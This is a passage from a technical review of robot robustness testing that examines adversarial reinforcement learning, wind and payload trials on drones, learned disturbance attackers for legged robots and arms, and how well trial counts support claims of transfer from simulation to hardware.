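Zhai, Luo and colleagues trained the controller for the racing quadrotor in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022). They wanted to keep the adversary from overpowering the controller, which it can easily do because an unstable machine is easier to topple than to balance.

Their remedy uses the idea of dissipation from control theory. A function *F* measures how much disturbance the system has stored up, much as a pendulum stores the energy of earlier pushes. At each step, the stored amount may grow only by what the new disturbance supplies, minus what the system's error uses up:

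$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(x_{t+1})\big] - F(x_t) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lambda^2 \lVert w_t \rVert - \lVert r_t \rVert\big)$$

Here $w_t$ is the disturbance, $r_t$ is the signal that measures performance, and λ sets how much effect a disturbance may have. Training enforces the inequality on average over the states that the policy visits. Adding it up over a whole run cancels every intermediate value of *F*. Since *F* is never negative, this leaves

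$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\lVert r_t \rVert \;\le\; \lambda^2 \sum_t \mathbb{E}\lVert w_t \rVert + 2F(x_0)$$

The total error is at most λ² times the total disturbance, plus an allowance for the starting state. Like the bounded cost ratio that Long and colleagues used for walking, this bound doesn't limit constraint violations that leave the error unchanged.

During training, the algorithm calculates how far each step violates the inequality and subtracts a multiple of that amount from both players' objectives. This gives the controller an extra incentive to steady the drone after a push and penalizes the adversary for attacks that disturb the drone more than their size justifies.

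The theory doesn't quite fit the trained networks. In control theory, *r* is an error, so a small total is good. Zhai and colleagues replace this error with the reward, which makes sense only if the reward itself measures error, as it can for a drone that has to match a commanded rotation speed. For a simulated robot rewarded for running fast, the same inequality would cap its speed. The proof also requires *F* to lie between two positive multiples of the reward, but in practice *F* is a network that learns the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice), which is often negative. The inequality is therefore best seen as a practical way to restrain the adversary that gives no guarantee for the finished controller.

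The inequality seems to work as a restraint. Zhai and colleagues trained simulated robots with fixed masses, tested them with 100 combinations of masses for two body parts, and counted the combinations in which a robot failed less than 2 percent of the time. For a hopping robot, the count averaged 38 with the inequality, 20 with ordinary adversarial training and 22 with domain randomization over the same masses. On two pendulum tasks, ordinary adversarial training broke down as the adversary's maximum force grew, while training with the inequality coped with stronger adversaries.

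### Three flights with a payload

The real quadrotor had a QAV250 racing frame and a Pixhawk flight controller. The network replaced only the innermost control loop, which makes the drone rotate at a commanded speed about each axis. The drone flew through two racing gates in three tests, carrying no payload, 63.3 g and 98.68 g. Zhai and colleagues describe no fans or wind, so the payload was the only deliberate disturbance. If the payload hung near the center of the drone, it disturbed this controller only mildly, because extra weight mainly requires more total thrust and the network controlled rotation.

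Zhai and colleagues also compared the network with a PID controller, a standard hand-designed controller that responds to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. The network's normalized average error was 39 percent lower in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and 63 percent lower in roll (0.12 against 0.32). In yaw it was 40 percent higher (0.072 against 0.051), which they call competitive. They report that the network mostly had to follow higher commanded rotation speeds than the PID controller did, and take this as proof of a faster response. But it also means the two controllers didn't follow the same commands.

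The flights don't isolate the effect of the adversary, because a learned controller trained without one ran only in simulation. No one measured whether the flights met a safety constraint, either. Contact with a gate would have been easy to count, but three flights would have been too few to estimate how often it happens.

Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, also tested with payloads and flew a domain-randomized policy for comparison. Their drone was a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor weighing 31.5 g. Training for the randomized policy applied random forces of up to 0.1 N along each axis, about a third of the drone's weight, and random torques of up to 0.001 newton-meters. With this policy, the real drone oscillated badly even without a payload. Its hovering error was 11.1 cm, compared with 7.4 cm for a policy trained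 without any disturbance, and the team judged the randomized policy too unsafe to test with added weight.

They blame domain randomization for preparing the policy for the worst case, but domain randomization maximizes average performance. They also suggest, more specifically, that a policy trained for strong new forces at any moment responds to sensor noise as if it were such a force. This is plausible, and a policy trained against an adversary could easily respond the same way, but they didn't train one.

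The paper's own controller estimates the current force and torque from the drone's recent motion and motor commands, and the policy takes this estimate as an input. The drone's hovering error stayed between 2.4 and 3.9 cm with payloads of up to 25 percent of its weight at the center or 11 percent on one arm. These payloads were within the training bounds. The heaviest center payload weighs 0.077 N, and the heaviest arm payload, 2.8 cm from the center, produces a torque of about 0.00095 newton-meters, just under the training limit.

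A 4.7 g weight swinging on a thread was less like the training disturbances. When the drone flew a figure eight with it, the error rose from 5.5 cm at 15 seconds per lap to 14.1 cm at 3 seconds, with a maximum of 22 cm. The reported flights stayed well within the 60 cm limit beyond which training counted a crash. Saj and colleagues don't report the number of flights or the crash rate.

### Collisions in fan wind

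Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *GustPilot*, did count collisions in wind. They flew a 50 g Crazyflie through gates while fans blew at it. A learned policy chose the drone's velocity, and a second controller turned that choice into motor commands. This second controller was either the Crazyflie's standard PID controller or one based on incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), which corrects the thrust directly from the measured acceleration:

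$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau_{\text{now}} + \big(a_{\text{wanted}} - a_{\text{measured}}\big)$$

Here, τ is the thrust divided by the drone's mass. The controller needs no model of the wind. If a gust accelerates the drone sideways at 2 m/s², the accelerometer measures that acceleration, and the next command cancels it after a short filtering delay.

Training used domain randomization, with one gate and one simulated fan whose position and strength changed from run to run. On the real drone, each controller flew ten trials in each of four scenarios. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published success scores.

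| Scenario | INDI: flights completed | INDI: gate hits | PID: flights completed | PID: gate hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 10/10 | 1 in 60 passes | 9/10 | 8 in 60 |
| Four fixed fans | 10/10 | 3 in 60 | 0/10 | 20 in 60 |
| One fan following the drone | 10/10 | 5 in 40 | 6/10 | 22 in 40 |
| Following fan and a moving gate | 9/10 | 5 in 40 | 0/10 | 28 in 40 |

Gate hits are the closest measure to a constraint in these flights. Although the drone completed 39 of 40 flights with INDI, its rate of gate hits rose from under 2 percent in still air to 12.5 percent with a fan following it. The PID controller's hit counts are probably too low in the two scenarios it never completed, because the drone couldn't hit any more gates after it crashed.

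A person carried the moving fan, so the wind differed between controllers. In the third scenario, the measured airspeed reached 3.5 m/s for INDI and 1.67 m/s for PID, so PID did worse than INDI despite facing weaker wind. The fans could produce 7 m/s, but no scored flight met more than 3.5 m/s.

That wind was within the training range. The strongest simulated jet slows from 10 m/s at the fan to about 4.4 m/s a quarter of a meter away. The flights differed from training in the number of gates and fans and in having a moving gate. They show that the lower-level controller can determine whether a learned policy works at all. They can't show whether training in simulated wind helped, because both controllers were used with a policy trained that way.

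In *WAND*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) flew a larger quadrotor among obstacles in fan wind of up to about 7.2 m/s. A network uses the last ten readings of thrust, orientation, acceleration and velocity, covering about a third of a second, to estimate the acceleration caused by the wind. The drone subtracts this estimate from the acceleration it commands, and the policy also takes the estimate as an input so that it can choose another route. The reward penalizes the policy for leaving less room downwind than 0.5 m plus 0.3 m for each m/s² of estimated disturbance, but no constraint enforces this margin.

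Each method was tested in ten flights in each of two indoor scenes. WAND succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. A version that compensated for the wind but didn't adapt its route succeeded in 13, and two published navigation methods without a wind estimate succeeded in 11 and 10. WAND's five-flight lead over the compensating version could be luck.

The published counts from the real flights don't separate collisions from timeouts, but one simulated test does. In a fixed layout with a steady 7.5 m/s crosswind, the compensating version collided in 20 percent of trials with the wind from one side and in all trials with it from the other. WAND had no failures in 20 trials with the wind from either side. Leaving room before a gust arrives can matter as much as resisting the gust when the constraint is to avoid collisions.

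WAND had trained with winds of up to 15 m/s, so 7.2 m/s was within its training range. But the simulated wind was the same everywhere in the room, so WAND had not trained on a narrow jet like the one a fan produces. The policy transferred to the real drone without further training, but Tang and colleagues had to adjust the estimator with about ten minutes of real flight data.

### When the rotors run out of thrust

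A drone can stay in one place only if its thrust cancels the combined force of wind and gravity:

$$\lVert F_w + m\,\mathbf{g} \rVert \;\le\; T_{\max}$$

The wind force is $F_w$, the vector **g** points downwards, and $T_{\max}$ is the most thrust that the rotors can produce together. If the wind blows horizontally, the forces form a right-angled triangle, and the largest wind force that the drone can withstand is

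$$F_{\max} = \sqrt{T_{\max}^2 - (mg)^2}$$

Saj and colleagues modeled the Crazyflie with a weight of 0.309 N and four rotors that each produce up to 0.148 N, or 0.592 N in total. It can withstand a sideways force of up to 0.505 N by tilting nearly 60 degrees, but a downward force of only 0.283 N. A payload of 25 percent of its weight reduces these limits to 0.449 N and 0.206 N.

If a steady sideways wind pushes the drone with 0.6 N, wind and gravity together exert 0.675 N. Even with the rotors at full thrust directly against that force, 0.083 N remains, which accelerates the drone at 2.6 m/s². A drone that starts from rest and has to stay within half a meter of its starting point would therefore leave the permitted region within about 0.62 seconds, however its policy was trained.

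If the set of permitted disturbances *W* includes a wind that exceeds the drone's thrust margin, the drone cannot stay safe forever from any starting state. An adversary that finds this wind wins every game, and the controller learns nothing useful from losing. This is one reason a stronger adversary can ruin training. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating the thrust margin first and setting the training bound below it.

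A gust that exceeds the margin by the same 0.083 N for only a tenth of a second moves the drone little more than a centimeter in that time, and the drone can recover afterwards. The usable margin is also smaller than the formula gives, because a quadrotor corrects its tilt by running some rotors faster than others, which it can't do when all four are at their maximum.

In GustPilot's simulator, wind force is proportional to the square of the airspeed, so a 3.5 m/s wind pushes the drone with 0.09 N and a 7 m/s wind with 0.36 N. If the 50 g drone had the rotors that Saj and colleagues modeled, its sideways margin would be 0.33 N. A 3.5 m/s wind, the strongest in a scored flight, would then have used about a quarter of that margin, and a steady wind at the fans' top speed of 7 m/s would have exceeded it. The real drone may have had stronger rotors, but success at 3.5 m/s is still weak evidence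 that it could handle 7 m/s.

### Realistic wind against simple gusts

Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, tested in simulation whether more realistic wind in training helps when the vehicle has enough thrust. Policies were trained in five wind conditions: no wind, single smooth gusts, random turbulence with a standard spectrum, turbulence with added vortices, and air flow from a detailed fluid simulation. Each policy was then tested at hovering in all five. The main vehicle was a 0.83 kg racing drone whose maximum thrust is 4.17 times its weight. The table lists crash rates, with 50 runs per entry.

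| Trained in | Still air | Gusts | Turbulence | Vortices | Fluid simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Gusts | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Turbulence | 8% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| Vortices | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fluid simulation | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Huang concludes that realism matters little and that training with simple gusts gave the lowest crash rate in every kind of test wind. The second claim doesn't match the last three columns of the table, where the policies trained with vortices had no crashes and those trained with gusts had one in 50 runs. A difference of one crash is too small to matter, so the first claim still holds, and simple gusts worked about as well as a compute-intensive fluid simulation.

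The racing drone did not reach its maximum thrust in any of the 6,750 test runs with learned policies. A second drone, which weighs 27 g and can produce thrust of 2.25 times its weight, was far more vulnerable. A wind of 8 m/s accelerates it by roughly 8 m/s², compared with 0.5 m/s² for the racer. Its learned policies crashed in 36 to 58 percent of runs in turbulence at that speed, and every controller failed at 12 m/s. Huang infers from this that control authority, the force a vehicle has available to correct its motion, limits robustness more than the realism of the training wind does.

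The comparison of the two drones supports this, but authority doesn't explain all the crashes. At 8 m/s, a hand-designed geometric controller crashed the same small drone in at most 10 percent of runs, so a lack of thrust can't explain the learned policies' much higher crash rates at that speed. Even at 12 m/s, thrust may not have been the immediate limit. By the formula above, the small drone can withstand a sideways acceleration of about 20 m/s², and scaling up the figure for 8 m/s gives a steady disturbance of at least 12 m/s². But holding position against that disturbance takes a tilt of more than 50 degrees, and the study counts any tilt above 60 degrees as a crash. Gusts could therefore end a run before the rotors reached their maximum thrust.

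Control authority limits what any controller can achieve, and these learned policies performed well below that limit. Huang trained none of them against an adversary, so the study does not show whether adversarial training would have brought them closer to it.

### Attacks on a claw's own joints

A robot arm bolted to a table doesn't have to hold itself in the air, but an adversary can still take away its authority by interfering with its motors. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, trained a policy against this kind of attack. The command that reaches the joints is

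$$a = u + \alpha w$$

where *u* is the policy's action, *w* is the adversary's, and every component of both lies between −1 and 1. The amplitude α was 0.6 in training. The two sides trained in turn for 20,000 episodes each, and a baseline policy trained for 20,000 episodes without disturbances.

The robot was D'Claw, a three-fingered claw that had to turn a three-armed object by 180 degrees within 40 time steps. Jian and colleagues trained the policies and the adversary in simulation, then ran the policies on the real claw. The success rates come from 50 repeats per setting.

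| Policy | Disturbance | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Random noise | 100% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Baseline | Random noise | 100% | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained | Learned attack | 100% | 86% | 4% | 2% |
| Baseline | Learned attack | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Within the training bound, the adversarially trained policy scored 86 percent under the learned attack, compared with 2 percent for the other policy. Beyond the bound, both policies almost always failed under the attack, although the adversarially trained one still handled random noise. A test with noise alone would have made it look robust at an amplitude of 0.8.

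The collapse at 0.8 has two possible causes. The amplitude exceeded the training bound, and the claw had little control authority left. An adversary that opposes every command at full strength leaves at most 0.2 of the normal range at α = 0.8. At α = 1 it leaves nothing, and no training could help, as with a drone in too strong a wind. Testing a policy trained at 0.8 would show how much of the collapse training could have prevented, but Jian and colleagues report that 0.6 gave the most robust policy.

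The disturbances changed the claw's commands in software, and nobody physically pushed it. The baseline was trained without noise, so the trials don't show whether training with random noise of the same size would have worked as well as training against an adversary. Success meant turning the object, with no constraint on how the claw did it.

Jian and colleagues also trained an arm to pick up a block while a second arm tried to stop it. The second arm learned to push the block off the table or get in the way. The adversarially trained arm succeeded in about 50 percent of attempts against this opponent and the baseline in about 30 percent, but all of these trials were simulated. Adversarial training brought no benefit against a second arm that moved at random.

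### Nudges and spills on a Franka arm

More recent trials on a Franka arm, a common seven-joint research robot, tested physical disturbances and an explicit constraint in separate studies, without adversarial training. Li, Torne and colleagues (2024) tested the disturbances in *Reconciling Reality through Simulation*, using a system they built called RialTo. A user scans a room, and RialTo turns the scan into a simulation where a policy practices one task, such as placing a book on a shelf. Training starts from about 15 human demonstrations and randomizes the starting positions of the robot and the objects.

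During the real trials, people moved the object or its target, closed the drawer that the robot was opening, or shifted the robot's base. RialTo succeeded in 75 percent of these runs, compared with 91 percent when only the starting positions varied. The success rate of a policy that only imitated the demonstrations fell from 25 to 5 percent under the same disturbances. Each figure averages several tasks, with at least ten runs per setting.

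These disturbances may have been less new to the policy than they seem. It had practiced with objects in many starting positions, and a book moved halfway through a run could end up in one of them. This probably explains much of RialTo's success, and it limits what the trials show about forces that act while the robot is moving. Li and colleagues didn't measure forces or score any constraint. They mention that policies trained without real demonstrations in the final stage came very close to the plate or book and occasionally knocked it over, but they didn't count how often.

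Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, did score a constraint. Their Franka arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nobody can easily write down a formula for spilling or simulate sweets in a soft bag, so the robot learned a world model, a network that predicts what its cameras will see after each action. The training data comprised 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. A second network learned to recognize a spill, and the safety filter computes a value from both:

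$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ \ell(z),\; \max_{u} V(z') \Big\}$$

The state *z* is the world model's compressed version of the camera images, *z'* is its prediction for the next step, and the margin ℓ is negative once a spill has happened. The filter takes over when the predicted value drops to a threshold. The equation resembles the one Nguyen and colleagues used for quadrupeds but has no minimum over disturbances. The filter relies on the bag behaving as predicted. The paper suggests using the worst of several predictions for extra caution, but the world model on the real arm makes only one prediction for each action.

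The researchers deliberately trained a bad task policy that grasps the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. The results are useful but come from a small number of runs, and four spills in 15 is still a high failure rate for a constraint that allows none.

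Nakamura and colleagues then replayed a recorded motion known to cause spills, using bags the robot had never handled. The filter prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colors, but not with two of the three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. A disturbance adversary could vary stiffness during training in a simulator, but this world model had learned from a single kind of bag, so there was no realistic way to make the bag stiffer in training without collecting more spills.

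## Learned attacks used as tests

A person testing a robot with a rope or a fan tries whatever disturbances come to mind. To search more systematically, some researchers freeze a trained controller and train a new adversary in simulation to make it fail. Because the frozen controller is part of the adversary's environment, they can train the adversary with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the robot falls. Long and colleagues tested their walking policies this way.

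If $\hat\mu$ is the attacker that comes out of training, the test measures the left side of

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \hat{\mu}) \;\le\; \max_{\mu}\,\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \mu)$$

while a worst-case claim concerns the right side. A single permitted attack that topples the simulated robot refutes the claim that no permitted attack can. An attacker that never wins proves little, because its training may have stopped too early or settled on a poor strategy.

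### Joints that are always too weak or too strong

Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, tried an early and very simple attack. They multiplied the torque command of each joint *i* by a constant:

$$a'_i = (1+\delta_i)\,a_i, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The errors stayed fixed throughout each walk, as if a motor were permanently weaker or stronger than its model. The search kept a population of candidate errors, mixed them to produce new ones, and scored each by the average reward over 100 simulated walks.

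The attack worked on Ant, a standard simulated quadruped, once ε reached 0.3. At 0.5, the best attack strongly changed three legs and barely changed the fourth, which unbalanced the gait. On a simulated humanoid, no attack up to 0.5 had any visible effect. Otomo and colleagues conclude that the humanoid is robust, perhaps because it fell so often in training that it learned to avoid falling.

That conclusion is too strong. On the humanoid, the evolutionary search did no better than random guessing, so there may have been nothing to find or the search may have failed. A constant error also can't be timed to a vulnerable moment in the stride. Zhang and colleagues' later attacker could distort torques only within the limits used for domain randomization, but it could time its attacks and falsify sensor readings. It defeated a humanoid policy trained with domain randomization in every run. The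 robots and policies differ, so this doesn't show that the earlier humanoid was fragile, only that an attack's failure depends as much on the attacker as on the robot. Otomo and colleagues did not test on hardware.

### A thousand games against the gameplay filter

Nguyen and colleagues ran a much harsher test on their own filter. They trained a separate attacker against each of four controllers, then played every controller against every attacker. Each pairing played 1,000 simulated games, using the same 1,000 starting states. They also tested two kinds of random disturbance, one drawn evenly from the permitted set and one drawn only from its extreme points. The table gives the percentage of games without a fall.

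| Controller | Random | Random extremes | Attacker trained on trained controller | Attacker trained on task policy | Attacker trained on gameplay filter | Attacker trained on critic-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained controller alone | 88 | 85 | 37 | 38 | 17 | 44 |
| Task policy alone | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gameplay filter | 84 | 89 | 42 | 35 | 3 | 45 |
| Critic-based filter | 86 | 86 | 37 | 34 | 10 | 44 |

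The gameplay filter stayed safe in 84 and 89 percent of games under random disturbances, but in only 3 percent against the attacker trained specifically against it. Nguyen and colleagues write that only this attacker exploits the filter. That is too favorable to the filter, since the other three attackers made the robot fall in 55 to 65 percent of games. The random disturbances all stayed within the training bound, so by the elevator standard, the falls they caused would have been enough to reject the worst-case claim in simulation without any learned attacker.

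Random forces are probably mild because they partly cancel out. If the simulator draws a new force every hundredth of a second, the average of ten consecutive draws is about a third as strong as a single draw. An attacker can keep pushing in the same direction until the robot tips.

The table also shows that training an attacker against a system can fail to find much stronger attacks on it. The critic-based filter stayed safe in 44 percent of games against the attacker trained against it, but in only 10 percent against the attacker trained against the gameplay filter. Both attackers could use the same forces, so the stronger attack was available to the first one too. The same happened with the trained controller alone, at 37 and 17 percent.

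This makes it risky to compare controllers by how each does against its own attacker. On that measure the gameplay filter looks far worse, at 3 percent compared with 37 and 44 percent for the other two trained systems. The gap is much smaller when each controller is judged by its worst result, which gives 3, 17 and 10 percent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the filter's robustness forced its attacker to learn better attacks, which then worked on the other controllers too. This may be right, but each controller had only one attacker, so a lucky training run is hard to rule out. The stress test does not support the idea that the gameplay filter is more robust than the critic-based one, although the gameplay filter did better on the real robot.

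### People search badly

The same filter lost 97 percent of simulated games but kept a real S40 upright in seven of ten runs with pulls, partly because the person with the rope was a weaker opponent than the simulated attacker. The rope was tied to the torso and could only pull, while the simulated attacker could also push, and at any point on the torso. The force gauge also gave a warning at 80 and 100 percent of the training bound.

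*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people are poor at finding attacks that topple a robot. In one experiment, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics tried to topple a simulated ANYmal quadruped running a basic controller without vision. Each had five minutes and a joystick that could push the body with up to 100 N along each axis and override the sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and their successful attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned attacker took 1.4 seconds, even though it was limited to five changes a second and had no access to the joint readings.

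Standard push tests were no better than the volunteers at making the robot fail. Shi and colleagues tried constant pushes, changing pushes, pushes at maximum force and short impacts, all in random directions, and saw no failure in 1,000 trials. Their learned attacker, using pushes of the same size, toppled the robot every time.

Experimenters with a rope may well be better attackers than volunteers with a joystick, because they know their robot and can feel it resist. But the share of pulls that a robot withstood is not an estimate of its safety under the worst pull.

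The simulated attacker may also be too strong. It can move a 50 N force from one end of the torso to the other in a single step, which no hand or gust of wind can do. It may also have learned to exploit the way the simulator approximates contact between the feet and the ground, in which case the robot would not fall on a real floor. The 97 percent figure therefore does not predict how often the real robot would fall under attack.

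A failure under sudden jumps in force still counts against the specification, which covers every force of up to 50 N anywhere on the torso. Nguyen and colleagues tell designers to exclude any condition they don't care about. If sudden jumps are irrelevant, a designer can limit how fast the force may change, retrain, and attack again. Replaying the attacks in a second physics engine would also help separate weaknesses of the filter from quirks of the simulator. Neither check would need a robot. None of the learned force attacks on the filter has a counterpart in hardware tests.

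### Keeping an attack realistic

Shi and colleagues put more effort into realism. Their main target was the walking policy that the winning team used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground. Training had already exposed this policy to noise and pushes, and failures in the field were rare. The attacker could change three things:

| What the attacker changes | Largest change | What it stands for |
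|---|---|---|
| Speed command | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning | A careless operator |
| Estimated body orientation | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw | Sensor and estimation error |
| Force on the feet | 15 N | Stumbling and slipping |

The force is small, about 3 percent of the weight of a 50 kg robot. The 3° limit comes from a motion-capture recording in which the real robot's orientation estimate was off by almost that much on flat indoor ground. Each change could vary by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so going from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds.

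The attacker's objective adds a further restraint:

$$\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}} + r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\Big] \;-\; \lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta_i \rVert_{\infty}$$

The first term subtracts one point from the attacker's reward for every step that the robot survives. The auxiliary reward $r^{\text{aux}}$ partly rewards the attacker for tilting the body, shaking it, or driving the motors past their torque limits. The last term multiplies the sizes of the weights in the attacker's network layers, with $\theta_i$ for layer *i*. Keeping this product small stops the output from changing sharply when the robot's state changes a little. Without this term, the attacker learned to flip between its most extreme outputs, which real estimation errors don't do.

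No single kind of change toppled the robot within these limits, but any two together did. This matches the experience that a well-developed controller usually fails for several reasons at once. Hardware tests that vary one disturbance at a time could miss such failures.

The attacker's reward also affected which failures it caused. When Shi and colleagues flipped the sign of the walking reward, the attacker made the robot track its commands poorly and waste torque but never knocked it over. An adversary trained to reduce performance may therefore be a poor test of a safety constraint. By changing the weights in the auxiliary reward, the researchers also trained attackers that made the body hit a front leg or pushed a knee motor past its torque limit. These attacks ran only in simulation, but they show that learned attacks can test constraints other than staying upright.

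### Three degrees on the real ANYmal

For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues left out the forces, which they couldn't reproduce accurately, and kept the false commands and orientation errors. Software can add both to a real robot exactly as in simulation. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the real ANYmal lost its balance on flat ground, and a safety stop ended the run before the robot hit the floor. When they reduced the errors to 2°, it stayed up. The results were the same in simulation.

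This agreement is good evidence that the attack exploits the controller and not just the simulator's physics. It doesn't show that 2° is a safe limit, because the milder attack was a scaled-down version of the stronger one, and an attacker trained at 2° from the start might have found a different attack that worked. Shi and colleagues also don't report how many attempts they made on the robot.

They call the risk of meeting such a failure in operation "non-negligible". The errors are realistic in size, but the attack also needs them to arrive in a harmful order while the operator happens to give harmful commands. Nobody has estimated how often that would occur by chance, and a controller with this weakness could walk for years without failing in this way.

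### Retraining and attacking again

Shi and colleagues then continued training the competition policy, with the learned attacker replacing the usual random disturbances 5 percent of the time. They kept the share low to avoid overcautious behavior. Average tracking error changed little, by at most 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

New attackers trained against the retrained policy failed, both in simulation and on the real robot, with orientation errors ranging from 0.1° to 5°. An operator also disturbed the real robot during these attacks without toppling it. In separate demonstrations on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance under the original policy and recovered better under the retrained one. The attacker could not create this kind of disturbance, but again there are no counts.

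A failed second attack is better evidence of robustness than no second attack, but another simulated experiment by Shi and colleagues shows how easily a weakness can survive a round of retraining. They trained a basic controller with random pushes mostly from the front and back, so that it was weak against pushes from either side. The first attacker learned to topple it by pushing from one side. Retraining fixed that weakness but left the other, which a second attacker then found. After a second round of retraining, the controller withstood stronger pushes from both sides. Shi and colleagues say their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. When they tested the competition policy, they also never attacked the 208 terrain heights it takes as input, so it may well have more weaknesses there.

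They also used the attackers to measure how robust each policy was. Starting from a successful attack, they reduced the permitted force until the simulated robot survived, and recorded the smallest range that still toppled it. This is close to the least force that makes a robot fall, which the rope tests don't provide, although a better attacker could always lower the figure. A policy trained without random pushes did worst on this measure, one trained with them did better, and one that was also retrained on attacks did best.

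### Attacks since 2024

Zhang and colleagues built on this work with their humanoid. In simulation, even a policy trained without disturbances succeeded in 77 percent of runs under random errors, but both it and the randomized policy scored zero under the learned attack. The adversarially trained policy withstood the attack in nearly every run. However, the team doesn't say whether it faced a new attacker or the kind it had trained with, and only a new one would make this a strict test. They did not run the learned attack on the real humanoid.

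Other recent attacks on quadrupeds have been tested only in simulation. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the Aliengo and ANYmal robots and counts any non-foot contact with the ground as a fall. Its fall rate is the number of falls divided by the number of control steps. A robot that fell two seconds into every four-second run would have a fall rate of 0.5 percent, because each run would contain one fall in 200 steps. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) rewards the attacker with the negative of the robot's reward. Attackers trained with that reward failed to topple the robot in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

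Attackers can also change the robot's surroundings. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes a search for varied terrains that make a legged robot fail, and notes that few studies have tried to generate failures for such robots. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes to an object's shape that cause a robot arm's fixed policy to fail. The team checked the harmful shapes on real grasping and insertion tasks and used them for further training. A shape is much easier to reproduce on hardware than a force that changes many times a second, so this kind of attack may be the most practical to repeat on a real robot.

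Learned attacks don't always do much more damage than random ones. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) compared adversarial and random changes to the aircraft model, with 1,000 trials per setting. The average maximum path error was 8.0 meters under adversarial changes and 6.5 under random ones for a learned controller, and 12.1 and 9.9 meters for a baseline, an increase of under a quarter in both cases. An aircraft can drift a little further from its path, whereas a legged robot pushed slightly too far falls over.

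### Steady forces beyond the training bound

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, tested larger forces than their adversary could use in training, but without a learned attacker. Their method, CoDRA, trains both players on a ratio of cost to disturbance:

$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \lVert w_t \rVert^2\big]}$$

The controller tries to lower the ratio, and the adversary tries to raise it. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. This discourages the adversary from simply applying larger forces, much as the ratio of Long and colleagues does, without anyone having to choose a fixed limit.

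The tests used two simulated tasks in which a cart balances a pole. In the harder task, the pole had two links, and the adversary could push the upper one with a force of up to 5 in the simulator's units. Lee and Lee then removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force. The CoDRA controllers never fell at forces up to 2. At 4, they fell in 8 percent of episodes, compared with 54 to 100 percent for the five main comparison methods. At 6, the only tested force above the adversary's limit, they fell in 78 percent of episodes and the comparison methods in 87 to 100 percent.

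Most of the advantage was therefore gone at a force just 20 percent above the bound. The result at 4 is in some ways more informative, because the adversary could choose that force. A steady push, chosen without any search, was enough to show that none of these controllers withstood everything within the bound. Lee and Lee caution that their sweep "is not a worst-case evaluation", and a new attacker might well have toppled the CoDRA controllers at a force of 2.

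Using a learned adversary did seem to matter in training, at least on this task. A controller trained with random forces had about four times CoDRA's cost at a force of 2, even though its random forces exceeded the adversary's bound in roughly a tenth of the steps. On the easier single-link task, CoDRA no longer did best. At a force of 6, more than twice that task's bound, its average cost was 34.1, compared with 28.8 for a controller trained without any disturbance, and the difference from the best method was within the variation between training runs. Both tasks were simulated, so the sweep doesn't show how the controllers would perform on a real machine.

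## Test rigs, trial counts and the statistics of a transfer claim

A simulator can apply exactly the same push to two policies, but on hardware somebody has to pull a rope, swing a weight or aim a fan, so the disturbance varies slightly between attempts. Teams also draw conclusions from few runs, often ten per policy. Both problems weaken the evidence for transfer, and the published trial counts are detailed enough to work out by how much.

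### Ropes, weights, fans and payloads

In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) list the usual ways of disturbing a legged robot: hand pushes, kicks, ropes, hockey sticks, thrown yoga balls and balls swung on strings. They complain that almost none of these give a repeatable or fair test.

A rope can at least carry a force gauge. Nguyen and colleagues used one that took 1,000 readings a second, and they tracked the rope's position to get the direction of each pull. At that rate, a kick lasting 0.02 seconds produces 20 readings, whereas a gauge that took ten readings a second would miss it four times out of five. They also published the force curve of every S40 run, so anyone can recompute their figures.

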